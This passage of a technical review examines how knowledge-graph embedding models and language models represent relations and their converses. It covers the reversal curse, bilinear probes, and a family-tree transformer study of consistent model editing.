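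Balažević and colleagues found that, on WordNet, the learned matrix for a symmetric relation between word forms was approximately symmetric, while the matrix for "hypernym" had no obvious structure. They trained a separate vector for the converse of every relation, so a natural next step would be to compare each converse's matrix with the transpose of the original relation's matrix.

### Adding the converse as a separate relation

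Training a separate vector for each converse is a common technique, which Lacroix and colleagues evaluated in detail. For every relation r, they add a second relation r⁻¹ with its own parameters, and for every fact (s, r, o) they add the fact (o, r⁻¹, s). To find a missing subject, they predict the object of the converse relation. For example, they answer "Who is the parent of Beth?" by predicting the object of "is the child of", with Beth as the subject.

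This raised CP's mean reciprocal rank on FB15k from 0.40 to 0.86, and ComplEx's from 0.80 to 0.86. The technique adds relatively few parameters, because graphs usually have many more entities than relations. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) calls it the most general way to predict subjects, since it works for any model that can predict objects, including neural networks.

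But CP loses the shared representation. The answer to "Who is Alice's child?" depends on h(Alice), the vector for "parent of" and t(Beth), while the answer to "Who is Beth's parent?" depends on h(Beth), the vector for "child of" and t(Alice). These two sets of parameters don't overlap, so the model stores the fact twice, and editing one copy leaves the other unchanged. No fixed operation turns the vector for "parent of" into the one for "child of" either. A model can therefore answer both questions very well and still fail both the read-out test and the edit test.

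The table below compares the models as originally defined, without these added relations. Each entity has one vector of length d, or two such vectors in CP and SimplE.

| Model | Symmetric relations | Asymmetric relations | Converse | One-to-many relations | Numbers per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | If the matrix is symmetric | Yes | Transpose | Yes | d² |
| DistMult | Always | No | Same as the relation | Yes | d |
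| CP | Possible, but not built in | Yes | No operation on the relation vector | Yes | d |
| SimplE | If both vectors are equal | Yes | Exchange the two vectors | Yes | 2d |
| ComplEx | If the weights are real | Yes | Conjugate | Yes | 2d |
| RotatE | If every entry is 1 or −1 | Yes | Opposite rotation | Only approximately | d angles |
| TuckER | If the mixed matrix is symmetric | Yes | Transpose of the mixed matrix | Yes | Length of r, plus a shared core |

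For WN18RR, a version of WN18 without converse relations, Balažević and colleagues used TuckER with entity vectors of length 200 and relation vectors of length 30. At these sizes TuckER has about 9.4 million parameters, 1.2 million of them in the core. ComplEx and SimplE have about 16.4 million, almost all in the entity vectors.

RESCAL, CP, SimplE, ComplEx and TuckER can represent any set of facts if their vectors are long enough, but the guarantees require very long vectors. For SimplE, the length proven to be sufficient is the number of entities times the number of relations, or the number of true facts plus one if that is smaller. On FB15k, which has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, the first of these is about 20 million. Practical models use a few hundred coordinates and rely on the facts having some structure, so a model will not necessarily learn everything the table lists it as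 able to represent.

### Do trained models discover converses?

Some graphs list a relation and its converse under separate names, as WN18 does with "hypernym" and "hyponym". A factorisation then has to learn from the data that the two are connected. RotatE's definition does not force such a pair to have opposite rotations, but in a 500-dimensional RotatE model trained on WN18, the angles for "hypernym" and "hyponym" added up to 0 or a full turn in every coordinate, so each rotation undid the other. The angles for "similar to", a symmetric relation, were all 0 or a half turn.

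Learning the connection improves scores on this benchmark, because the training data often contain the converse of a test fact. *RotatE* cites an estimate that almost 81 per cent of the test facts in FB15k follow from a training fact about the same two entities, in one order or the other. WN18RR removes this shortcut. ComplEx's mean reciprocal rank is 0.94 on WN18 and 0.44 on WN18RR, and RotatE's is 0.95 and 0.48. The two sets differ in other ways (for example, WN18 has 18 relations and WN18RR has 11), but much of the success on WN18 probably came from using converse facts in the training data.

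A model can use the same parameters for both directions of a relation and still predict one direction more accurately than the other. On the one-to-many relations of FB15k, RotatE scored 0.93 when predicting the single subject and 0.61 when predicting one of the many objects. ComplEx, which also shares its parameters across directions, scored 0.91 and 0.66. The test removes other known correct answers from the ranking, so these differences do not arise merely because several answers are correct. If a language model names people's parents more reliably than their children, that alone does not show that it stores the two directions separately.

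### Compressing the relation maps of language models

The designers of a link predictor choose its bilinear score and train the entity vectors to fit it, so facts about the formula, such as the role of the transpose, hold by construction. A language model learns its activations by predicting text, so whether a bilinear score describes them is an empirical question.

Christ and colleagues connect the two lines of work. Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations give 47 matrices for GPT-J, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Stacked together, they form a three-way tensor with about 788 million entries. Christ and colleagues asked whether a much smaller tensor could do the same job. They did not compress the existing matrices, however, but trained the small tensor from scratch:

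1. Three matrices project the language model's vectors for the subject, the relation and the object into smaller spaces.
2. A small core tensor joins the three spaces, as in TuckER.
3. Supplying the relation's vector turns the whole network into one matrix, with a bias, for that relation.
4. This matrix carries the subject's vector to an output, which GPT-J's final step decodes into a word.
5. Training adjusts the small network to make the first token of the right answer more likely, while GPT-J itself stays fixed.

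They also tried a core made of three small tensors joined in a triangle. In both designs, apart from the bias, the score for a candidate word is linear in each of the subject's vector, the relation's vector and the vector GPT-J uses to decode that word. For a fixed relation, the score is therefore bilinear in the other two vectors.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters, over 780 times fewer than the stack, gave the right answer more often than the original method, which averaged 0.41. They also did better than separate low-rank matrices for each relation. Passing the relation's vector through an extra nonlinear network beforehand made the results worse, so a linear dependence on the relation seems to be enough.

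The comparison with the original method favours the small networks, because that method estimated each map from eight examples, whereas the networks trained directly on the right answers. The networks did generalise to new subjects, but only modestly. They did at least as well as always guessing a relation's most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger set of 79 relations, they averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for guessing.

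Christ and colleagues tried each map on other relations' subjects and found that many maps extract the same broad properties, which partly explains why they compress well. The maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, a university degree and an occupation were interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Other overlaps had little to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. But the 47 original relations overlap relatively little, so shared meaning does not explain all of the compression.

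The relations in each group mostly share a kind of answer, such as a country or a gender. If the maps extract properties in this way, a relation and its converse should often belong to different groups, because their answers differ in kind. The map from cities to countries would be more similar to the map from foods to countries than to the map from countries to capitals. That would count against a relation and its converse sharing one matrix, though the published results do not test this.

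Christ and colleagues also tested whether the network could produce maps for relations it had not trained on. In the set of 79, it succeeded only for relations so similar to a training relation that their maps were interchangeable. By contrast, when they trained it on three-quarters of 50 arithmetic relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", its maps for the remaining quarter were right 96 per cent of the time on average. When they replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on new ones.

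The arithmetic relations include 24 pairs of converses, such as adding 6 and subtracting 6. The larger set also has "young animal", which takes "sheep" to "lamb", and "grown animal", which seems to be its converse. Christ and colleagues never treat these as pairs, and their data label whether each relation is symmetric but don't identify its converse. In a random split, some held-out subtractions would have had the matching addition in the training set, and the results do not show whether this helped.

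These relations would make a good test of converses. A researcher could hold out every subtraction, train the network only on additions, and derive the subtraction maps by a fixed operation. If numbers lie along an axis, the operation might be to flip the sign of the bias. If the network represents addition as a rotation, the operation would be the opposite rotation. The transpose has the same problem as the inverse, because the subject's and the object's vectors come from different layers. A bilinear probe that takes both entities' activations from the same layer avoids this problem.

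## What models answer when a relation is asked in reverse

In a bilinear encoding, one matrix scores both a relation and its converse. A model that used such a matrix for both could learn a fact stated one way and answer questions that ask for it in reverse. Language models often fail to answer these reversed questions about facts they learned in training, but they do much better when the fact is in the prompt.

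### Facts learned in one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. For 30 facts, every training document put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every document put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

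When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50.0 per cent of the time and the right name 96.7 per cent. It scored 0.1 per cent on descriptions and 0.0 per cent on names when the order was reversed, and did not even give the right name a higher probability than a random one. Smaller GPT-3 models and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 1 failed in the same way.

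*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always give a valid converse. For parenthood, the proper test gives the model the parent and asks for the child.

Berglund and colleagues ran a similar test using facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success.

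The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 79 per cent covers all the questions about parents, while the 33 per cent covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Choosing facts that a model can recall in one direction tends to make the other direction look worse. The parents are also mostly less famous than their children, so texts about them are rarer. The experiment with invented people is much better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of every fact.

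### Newer models

Fine-tuning models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 still produces the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on three sets of invented facts. With ordinary next-token training, the model scored close to zero on reversed questions, although many other facts in the training data appeared in both orders.

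The gap is much smaller for real facts in the largest models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the entity that comes second in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first. When GPT-5 answered without first reasoning step by step, it recalled 82.9 per cent of facts from direct questions and 74 per cent from reverse questions. Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

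These rates count only facts that a model "encodes", meaning that it supplies the second entity when given the preceding text. This again selects facts that the model can produce in the forward direction. The effect should be small for GPT-5, which encodes at least 95 per cent of the facts, but it could be large for the smaller models. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the models were trained on each fact in reverse, so the results do not show that GPT-5 can infer a converse missing from its training data.

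Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple-choice ones. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But multiple choice also lets a model answer a reverse question with forward knowledge. Suppose a model can recall Alice when asked for Beth's mother, but can't recall Beth when asked for Alice's child. If the options for "Who is Alice's child?" include Beth and Dan, it can recall the mother of each and choose the one whose mother is Alice. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way if the model first generates some candidates and then checks them.

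### What next-token training changes

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) explains the curse in a model simple enough to analyse. Every text in it has two tokens, and the model predicts the second from the first. If the tokens' vectors have length one and are at right angles, we can write the model as a table Θ in which the entry Θᵢⱼ is the score for token j after token i:

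p(j | i) = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Θᵢₖ)

Training on "i, then j" minimises −log p(j | i), which depends only on row i of Θ. One step of gradient descent with step size η adds η(1 − p(j | i)) to Θᵢⱼ and subtracts ηp(k | i) from every other entry Θᵢₖ in the row. The reverse prediction, p(i | j), uses row j, which this step does not change.

For example, suppose the tokens are Alice, Beth, Carol and Dan, and every entry of Θ starts at zero. We train the model on "Beth, Alice", which stands for "Beth's mother is Alice". After one gradient step of size 1, the entry in row Beth and column Alice rises to 0.75, and the other three entries in row Beth fall to −0.25. Row Alice still contains only zeros, so if we ask for Alice's child, the model assigns each of the four names a probability of one quarter.

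However, the *column* for Alice now contains 0.75 in row Beth and zero everywhere else, so a researcher could transpose Θ and read off that Beth is Alice's child. The table therefore passes the read-out test, even though the model that uses it fails to answer the reverse question. The reversal curse in this example comes from how the model uses its parameters, not from a lack of information in them.

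The paper proves that the error on reversed pairs can stay large while the error on the training pairs becomes arbitrarily small, even if the model starts from parameters that fit other pairs in both orders. The paper traces the failure of one-layer transformers to the same asymmetry in their weights.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether the training objective matters using GLM, a language model that can learn either to predict the next token or to fill in a missing stretch of text using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned it each way on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented people, with the names first, and then asked for the name given the description. The two-billion- and ten-billion-parameter versions both scored 0 per cent after next-token training, but 88 and 74 per cent respectively after training on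 filling in blanks.

Training a model to use the words on both sides of a hidden word is not enough for it to answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words but never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy on reversed questions fell from between 16.7 and 100 per cent to 0 per cent on all three data sets where they could run this test. So the successful models did not infer the converse from forward predictions alone, because their training had included predicting the first entity from the second. Similarly, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

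Next-token training does not always lead to the reversal curse, though. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its fine-tuning data. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with the right data.

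### An entity as subject and as object

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes that transformers represent an entity differently as a subject and as an object. The lower layers turn the subject's name into a vector, and the upper layers build a vector for the object the model is about to name. If an entity's two vectors are unrelated, what the model learns about the entity as an object does not help when the entity is the subject. CP, the factorisation that gives each entity separate subject and object vectors, has the same problem.

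The first experiment used no names. Each entity and each relation was a single token with its own trainable vector, and the model predicted the object from the subject and the relation. There were six one-to-one relations, each with its converse. The training data contained both directions of the facts about one group of entities but only one direction of each fact about a second group. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers predicted the missing directions with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975.

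A difference in settings may explain why this result seems to conflict with the proof for the two-token model. In the two-token model, learning changes only the table of scores, and the token vectors stay fixed. Wang and Sun trained the entity vectors too, and their model seems to have used the same vector for an entity whether it was the input or a possible answer. Training on "Beth's mother is Alice" could then change Alice's vector in a way that helps the model answer when she is the subject.

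Wang and Sun next gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with each token appearing in ten different names. Ordinary transformers trained to predict the names scored 0.0 per cent on the reversed questions missing from training, however many layers they had. To make the subject and object vectors match, Wang and Sun then trained a model to predict the vector that its own lower layers compute from the object's name, instead of the name itself. This model answered many of the reversed questions, but it did worse with more layers and when more entities shared each token.

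They attribute the remaining errors to interference between entities. Suppose that a layer computes the vectors a = Vα and b = Vβ for two entities, where α and β are the layer's hidden activations and V is a shared matrix. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b, then a training step of size η on both entities changes a by

−η‖α‖²g_a − η(α·β)g_b

The second term comes from the other entity and vanishes only if α and β are at right angles, which is less likely when the names overlap. Wang and Sun reduced the interference with a memory layer, which gives each name nearly its own set of parameters, and accuracy rose considerably. But adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, which suggests the mismatch between subjects and objects is a separate problem.

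These experiments show that matching the two vectors can make reversal possible in a small model. They are less direct evidence that a mismatch causes the curse in large language models, because the new design also changed the training objective. The design relied on knowing which layer contains the entity's vector and that every name belongs to exactly one entity. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solutions depend heavily on such knowledge and are specific to this task. Transformers trained on family trees can also avoid the curse, so their remedy is not the only one.

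### Relations stated in the prompt

When Berglund and colleagues repeated their test with the facts in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed 97 to 100 per cent of them. The task was easy because the prompt gave three worked examples and stated the fact just before the question. A model could answer by copying the half of the statement that the question left out, without representing who has which role.

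Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, ConvRe, in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*. It has 1,240 facts and 17 relations. The prompt gives a familiar relation the meaning of its converse, for example by defining "(x, has part, y)" to mean that y has a part called x. The model must then choose which of two English sentences matches "(?, has part, hilt)", or which of two such expressions matches an English sentence.

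With the usual definitions, GPT-4 scored 98.7 per cent when choosing sentences and 93.6 per cent when choosing expressions. With the converse definitions, it scored 22.7 and 17.1 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The answer format was the same, so it cannot explain the drop. GPT-4 mostly answered as if the relation had its usual meaning. A hint, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised its score above 90 per cent for choosing sentences, but expressions remained difficult. These results, from 2023, measure how well a model follows an unusual definition, so they do not show that GPT-4 failed to understand ordinary phrases such as "is the child of".

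Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, used ordinary definitions and sentences. Their benchmark has 5,457 examples and 27 relation labels, drawn from the FewRel and TekGen data sets. For example, one sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the model must identify the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr" and, separately, "from Niels Bohr to Aage". It chooses among a relation, its converse and an unrelated relation. The table gives macro-F1 scores in per cent, which combine precision and recall and weight every relation label equally. "Forward" means from the first entity in the data set's ordering to the second.

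| Model | FewRel: forward | FewRel: reverse | FewRel with descriptions: forward | FewRel with descriptions: reverse | TekGen: forward | TekGen: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
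| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 25.0 |

The scores of 1 to 3 per cent probably reflect the format of the answers. A model that recognised the relation but ignored its direction would give the same answer to both questions and get one of them right. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. To do as badly as Mistral and Qwen2.5, a model would have to choose the unrelated relation almost every time, swap the two directions consistently, or answer in a form that was not counted as valid. Invalid answers are the most likely explanation, since adding a description of each relation to the options raised Qwen2.5's reverse score from 2.7 to 69.6 per cent. Replacing the names of the entities with invented ones then lowered it to 14.4 per cent. Efeoglu and Paschke do not report how many answers were invalid, so we can't be sure.

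The answer key also conflicts with the description supplied with one of the options. The key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, which fits the reading "Aage is the child of Niels Bohr". But the description defines "child" as a relation in which the *subject has the object* as a child. On that definition, the right answer is "father", and a model that follows the description is marked wrong.

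Averaged over models and relation pairs, scores on FewRel were higher in reverse, at 54.1 against 35.0 per cent, a statistically significant difference. On TekGen they were almost equal, at 54.6 against 56.4 per cent. The FewRel difference may not come from direction itself, because the right labels also differ between the two directions, and some may be easier to recognise. The benchmark therefore shows that these small models are unreliable, but it does not show that one direction of a stated relation is generally harder for them.

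### The same answers from different encodings

A model's ability to answer the converse question is weak evidence of how it stores the fact. The two-token model cannot answer the reversed question, even though it stores information that its transpose would reveal. A model trained on both orders could answer both questions by storing the fact twice, as knowledge-graph models do when researchers add each converse as a new relation.

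Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had overcome the reversal curse to see which of these they had learned. They compared the hidden activations in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered the forward question and the reversed one. The two activations were far apart, and in one type of model they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. They also trained a linear probe on differences between activations to check whether the step from a fact to its reverse had a recognisable direction. In models trained to predict the next token after a copy of the text with some words hidden, the probe could not distinguish these steps from steps to unrelated facts. In models trained only to fill in hidden words, it mainly confused them with steps to other facts about the same entity. They conclude that both types of model probably store a fact and its reverse as separate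 entries.

This is good evidence against a single vector for each fact and against a fixed offset between its two directions, but weaker evidence against a shared matrix. Just before answering, the activation has to help predict Alice in one case and Beth in the other, so the two activations should differ even if the model stores the fact only once. In the earlier bilinear example, the vectors that pick out Beth's parent and Alice's child are at right angles, although the same matrix produces both. A probe for a fixed offset would also miss a transpose. The edit test would give better evidence about whether the two directions share a matrix.

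## A transformer trained on family trees

The best way to test whether a model stores both directions of a relation in one matrix is to control what it learns, fit a matrix to its activations, and then edit a fact. Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues (2025) did all three in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained transformers from scratch on the family trees of invented people. Some of the models could answer questions about parents without having seen those questions in training, and in these models a bilinear probe worked far better than a linear map or a fixed offset. This is the most direct evidence so far for a shared matrix, though one of the main tests adds less evidence than it seems to.

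### The families

The data describe 1,000 families of ten people each, using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each fact is a short sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", which means Emily's husband is Curtis. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last names. Each document contains all the facts about one family, and the training data include 1,000 versions of each document with the sentences in different random orders.

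The two sample families in the paper have the same structure. Two couples each have a son and a daughter. The son of one couple is married to the daughter of the other, and they also have a son and a daughter. This gives 36 facts, and every question has only one answer, because nobody has two sons or two sisters.

The training data included all 36 facts for 500 of the families. For the other 500, Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers. A model could therefore learn that Ebony's son is Julian, but not directly that Julian's mother is Ebony. The researchers tested whether the model could complete "Julian Scott Wall mother". To do so, it has to reverse the order of the names and choose between Julian's two parents.

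The task is easier than Berglund and colleagues' test with invented people because the 500 complete families show how parents and children correspond. The sentences are also in random order, so Julian's name often comes shortly before Ebony's in a document, even though no sentence has them in that order.

### Which models infer the missing parents

Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, using three random seeds at each of nine strengths of weight decay from 0 to 6. Each model had 12 layers, 206 million parameters and activations with 896 coordinates. All of them recalled the training facts perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing parents. At higher settings, some models still did badly and others were almost perfect.

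The researchers call a model "reversal cursed" if it got less than 40 per cent of the missing parents right, and "not reversal cursed" if it got more than 98 per cent. Each family has three mothers, so a score just under 40 per cent is only slightly better than the 33 per cent a model would get by guessing among them.

Kim and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours learning a general structure over memorising each fact separately. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because models trained with the same weight decay but different random seeds had different outcomes.

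*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports a similar success in transformers trained from scratch on invented relatives. When the training data included "A is the father of B" but not the converse, the models named A's son more than 95 per cent of the time under suitable conditions. However, A still comes before B in this question, as it did in the training data. Accuracy also fell below 5 per cent when the number of training families rose to 200,000.

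### Three kinds of probe

Kim and colleagues took each person's activation at the last token of their name. They fitted probes for each relation and layer on 125 complete families and tested them on another 125.

The linear map came from the method of Hernandez and colleagues, which averages the model's derivatives over a few examples, in this case ten. The offset was the average difference between the object's and the subject's activations. For the bilinear probe, they looked for a matrix M that makes sᵀMo close to 1 for related pairs and close to 0 for all others, by minimising

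‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + λ‖M‖²

Here each row of A is the activation for one of the 1,250 people, and X is the relation's table of zeros and ones. The squared length ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and λ sets how strongly to penalise large entries in M. This is a form of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters.

Each relation has three possible objects per family. A probe that finds the right family and the right kind of person but ignores who the subject is would therefore be right one third of the time.

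| Probe | Models that infer the missing parents | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Near or below one third | Low on average, but high for certain relations in a few models |
| Fixed offset | High for husband and wife, near zero for the rest | Low |
| Bilinear score | Above 95 per cent at its peak in layers 6 to 9, and high for all eight relations | Low |

The offset results come close to the missing test of whether subtracting a relation's offset gives its converse. If each person has a single vector, the average offsets for husband and wife are opposites by construction, and since both also worked in new families, reversing the sign of one gave the other relation there. This did not work for brother and sister, although they are also one-to-one in these families.

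A bilinear probe can succeed even when a model uses offsets. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a bilinear probe reached 81.1 per cent accuracy in a model whose main mechanism, according to the paper, is an additive direction. The offset probe's failure on six of the eight relations is therefore an important part of the family-tree evidence.

### Is the comparison fair?

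Each bilinear matrix has about 803,000 entries, and the families used to fit it contained at most 750 true pairs per relation. A probe that large could memorise many of the pairs, but that would not help with the test families, which contain different people. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the same argument about probes tested on unseen words.

A common check for memorisation is a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech. Kim and colleagues do not report a control task, but the models that failed to infer the missing parents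 serve a similar purpose. The bilinear probe did badly on them even though they had the same architecture and training data as the other models, so the probe's capacity alone can't explain its success on those others.

The comparison with the linear map is less fair, because the bilinear probe was fitted to the right answers while the linear map was estimated from derivatives. Using up to 500 examples instead of ten did not improve the map, but a map fitted to the answers might have done better. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted maps from the subject's activation to the vector that a model uses to decode the answer's first token, and found a linear signal in all five pretrained models they tested.

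The bilinear score is also closer to a linear map than the contrast suggests, because

sᵀMo = (Mᵀs)·o

The subject's vector still goes through a linear map, Mᵀ, but the output only has to match the right person better than it matches anyone else. So the results do not show that these relations are nonlinear in the subject.

The probe results also apply only to the complete families, for which the training data contained both directions of every fact. They do not show how the model represents the parents it had to infer.

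### Why the transposes match

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the transpose of a fitted matrix scores the converse relation. They used the transpose of the husband matrix to find wives and the transpose of the wife matrix to find husbands, and they did the same with brothers and sisters. In the models that infer the missing parents, accuracy was high in the same layers where the bilinear probe worked best. Kim and colleagues conclude that the matrices predict individual facts and also obey the algebra of relations.

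But the fitting method already guarantees most of this result. The paper does not make this argument, but it follows from the formulas in its appendix. In these families, the table for "wife" is exactly the transpose of the table for "husband". Transposing a matrix rearranges its entries without changing their sizes, so for any M,

‖X_husband − AMAᵀ‖² = ‖X_wife − AMᵀAᵀ‖²

and M and Mᵀ also have the same penalty. Mᵀ therefore fits the wives exactly as well as M fits the husbands. Ridge regression has only one best solution for a given positive λ, so if λ is the same for both relations,

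M_wife = (M_husband)ᵀ

This is true for any vectors in A, even random ones. The solution in the appendix confirms it. Written in terms of the singular values σᵢ of A, the solution multiplies each entry by σᵢσⱼ / (σᵢ²σⱼ² + λ), a factor that stays the same when i and j are swapped. The argument also applies to brother and sister, because every sister in the sample families has exactly one brother and every brother has exactly one sister.

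Using the transposed husband matrix to find wives is therefore the same as using the wife probe, whose accuracy had already been measured, unless the two have different values of λ. This is possible because the researchers searched for the best λ separately for each relation and layer.

The bilinear encoding still passes the read-out test for these two pairs of relations. A matrix fitted only to husbands, once transposed, correctly identifies wives in new families with no further fitting, which the algebra alone does not guarantee. But the accuracy of the two bilinear probes already implies this result, so the transpose test is not a separate finding.

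The transposes tested did not include parenthood. None of the eight relations is the converse of "father", because a father's children can be sons or daughters, and sons and daughters also have mothers. Adding the tables for "father" and "mother" gives everyone's parents, and adding the tables for "son" and "daughter" gives everyone's children, so the two sums are transposes of each other. For a fixed λ, the ridge solution for a sum of tables is the sum of the separate solutions. Transposing M_father + M_mother must therefore give M_son + M_daughter, so testing this would add just as little.

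A more informative test would use two vectors for each person, one from sentences where they are the subject and one from sentences where they are the object. The husband and wife matrices would then not have to be transposes of each other. If they were, it would suggest that the model represents people in much the same way in both positions, which Wang and Sun argue transformers often fail to do.

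### Products of matrices

In these families, the husband of someone's mother is their father, so Kim and colleagues tested whether multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gives a matrix that finds fathers. They also derived "mother" from "father" and "wife", "daughter" from "son" and "sister", and "son" from "daughter" and "brother". All four products worked well in the models that infer the missing parents and badly in the others.

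These results are not guaranteed in the way that the transposes are. Suppose that everyone's vector has length one and that all the vectors are at right angles. The matrix for a relation can then be a sum of outer products, one for each related pair. If Beth's mother is Alice and Alice's husband is Frank, the product of the two matrices contains

(Beth Aliceᵀ)(Alice Frankᵀ) = Beth (Alice·Alice) Frankᵀ = Beth Frankᵀ

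which correctly pairs Beth with her father. (The paper writes the two matrices in the opposite order, which is the usual order for matrices that act on column vectors.) But if Carol is another mother, married to George, the product also contains

(Beth Aliceᵀ)(Carol Georgeᵀ) = (Alice·Carol) Beth Georgeᵀ

This wrongly pairs Beth with George unless Alice's and Carol's vectors are at right angles. The 1,250 people used to fit the probes can't all have vectors at right angles to each other in 896 dimensions, and people in one family may have especially similar vectors because they share a name. The products can therefore fail even if each matrix fits its own relation well. The products' success is better evidence of a common structure than the transposes are, although it depends on how the model arranges the people as well as on how it represents the relations.

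### Giving someone a new husband

In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues separately edited 50 facts of the form "A's husband is B" from the complete families, changing A's husband to another person, B′, with the same family name. For each edit, they fine-tuned a model on the new sentence, changing only the output weights of the feed-forward network in one layer. They repeated this for each of the 12 layers.

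They then checked whether the model had also changed its answers to related questions:

- B′'s wife should now be A.
- The father of A's children should now be B′.
- B′'s son and daughter should now be A's children.

Both groups of models learned the new husband almost perfectly. The models that had inferred the missing parents also answered most of the related questions correctly, while the others almost always got them wrong. The first group also lost less accuracy on unrelated facts.

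This meets most of the edit test for "husband" and "wife", because training on one direction changed the answer in the other. The measures do not cover whether the model stops naming A as the wife of her old husband, B. The appendix calls B′ "another female entity" from the same family, where "female" seems to be a mistake for "male". If B′ is an existing relative, he may already have a wife and children, and it is unclear which facts about him should change.

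For each model, Kim and colleagues took the bilinear probe's accuracy and the success rate on related questions after an edit, using the highest value from any layer for each. The two values were strongly correlated across models (R² = 0.939). The researchers conclude that a bilinear representation is the key to consistent editing.

The correlation does not show that the matrix causes edits to spread. Most of the models may fall into two clusters, one that does well on both measures and one that does poorly on both. That would be enough to produce a high R² even if the measures are unrelated within each cluster. Weight decay and the random seed could also affect both measures separately.

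Edits spread best when the researchers made them in layers 1 to 4, whereas the bilinear probe worked best in layers 6 to 9. The researchers suggest that an edit has to reach the representation while the model is still forming it. This is plausible, but it also means that they never changed the bilinear structure directly. A causal test would move A's activation in layer 7 just enough for the husband matrix to score B′ highest, then check whether the model names B′ as her husband. Kim and colleagues suspect that particular attention heads compute the bilinear scores, and propose a related experiment that intervenes on heads that behave like the fitted matrices.

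Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded instead that models that overcome the reversal curse probably store a fact and its converse separately. The two studies trained their models differently, so both conclusions could be right.

### A place in the family tree

The regular shape of the families may have let the successful models learn something simpler. If every family has the same shape, each person has one of ten places in the tree, such as "daughter of the youngest couple". A model could store one code for a person's family and another for their place. The husband matrix would then only need to match people from the same family and connect three pairs of places.

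This would explain most of the results. The model could work out a person's place from a few facts about them, then infer their missing parents from the places of the others. The matrices for different relations would combine correctly because they all connect the same ten places. An edit that put B′ in B's place would give him B's wife and children.

The published experiments do not test this account. One test would be to fit a bilinear probe to an arbitrary pairing of places that the training sentences never mention. If the probe did as well as it does for husbands, the activations would encode people's places, and the probe's matrix would reveal little about how the model represents marriage in particular. A second test would be to vary the number of children, so that no fixed set of places fits every family.

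### Evidence from other models

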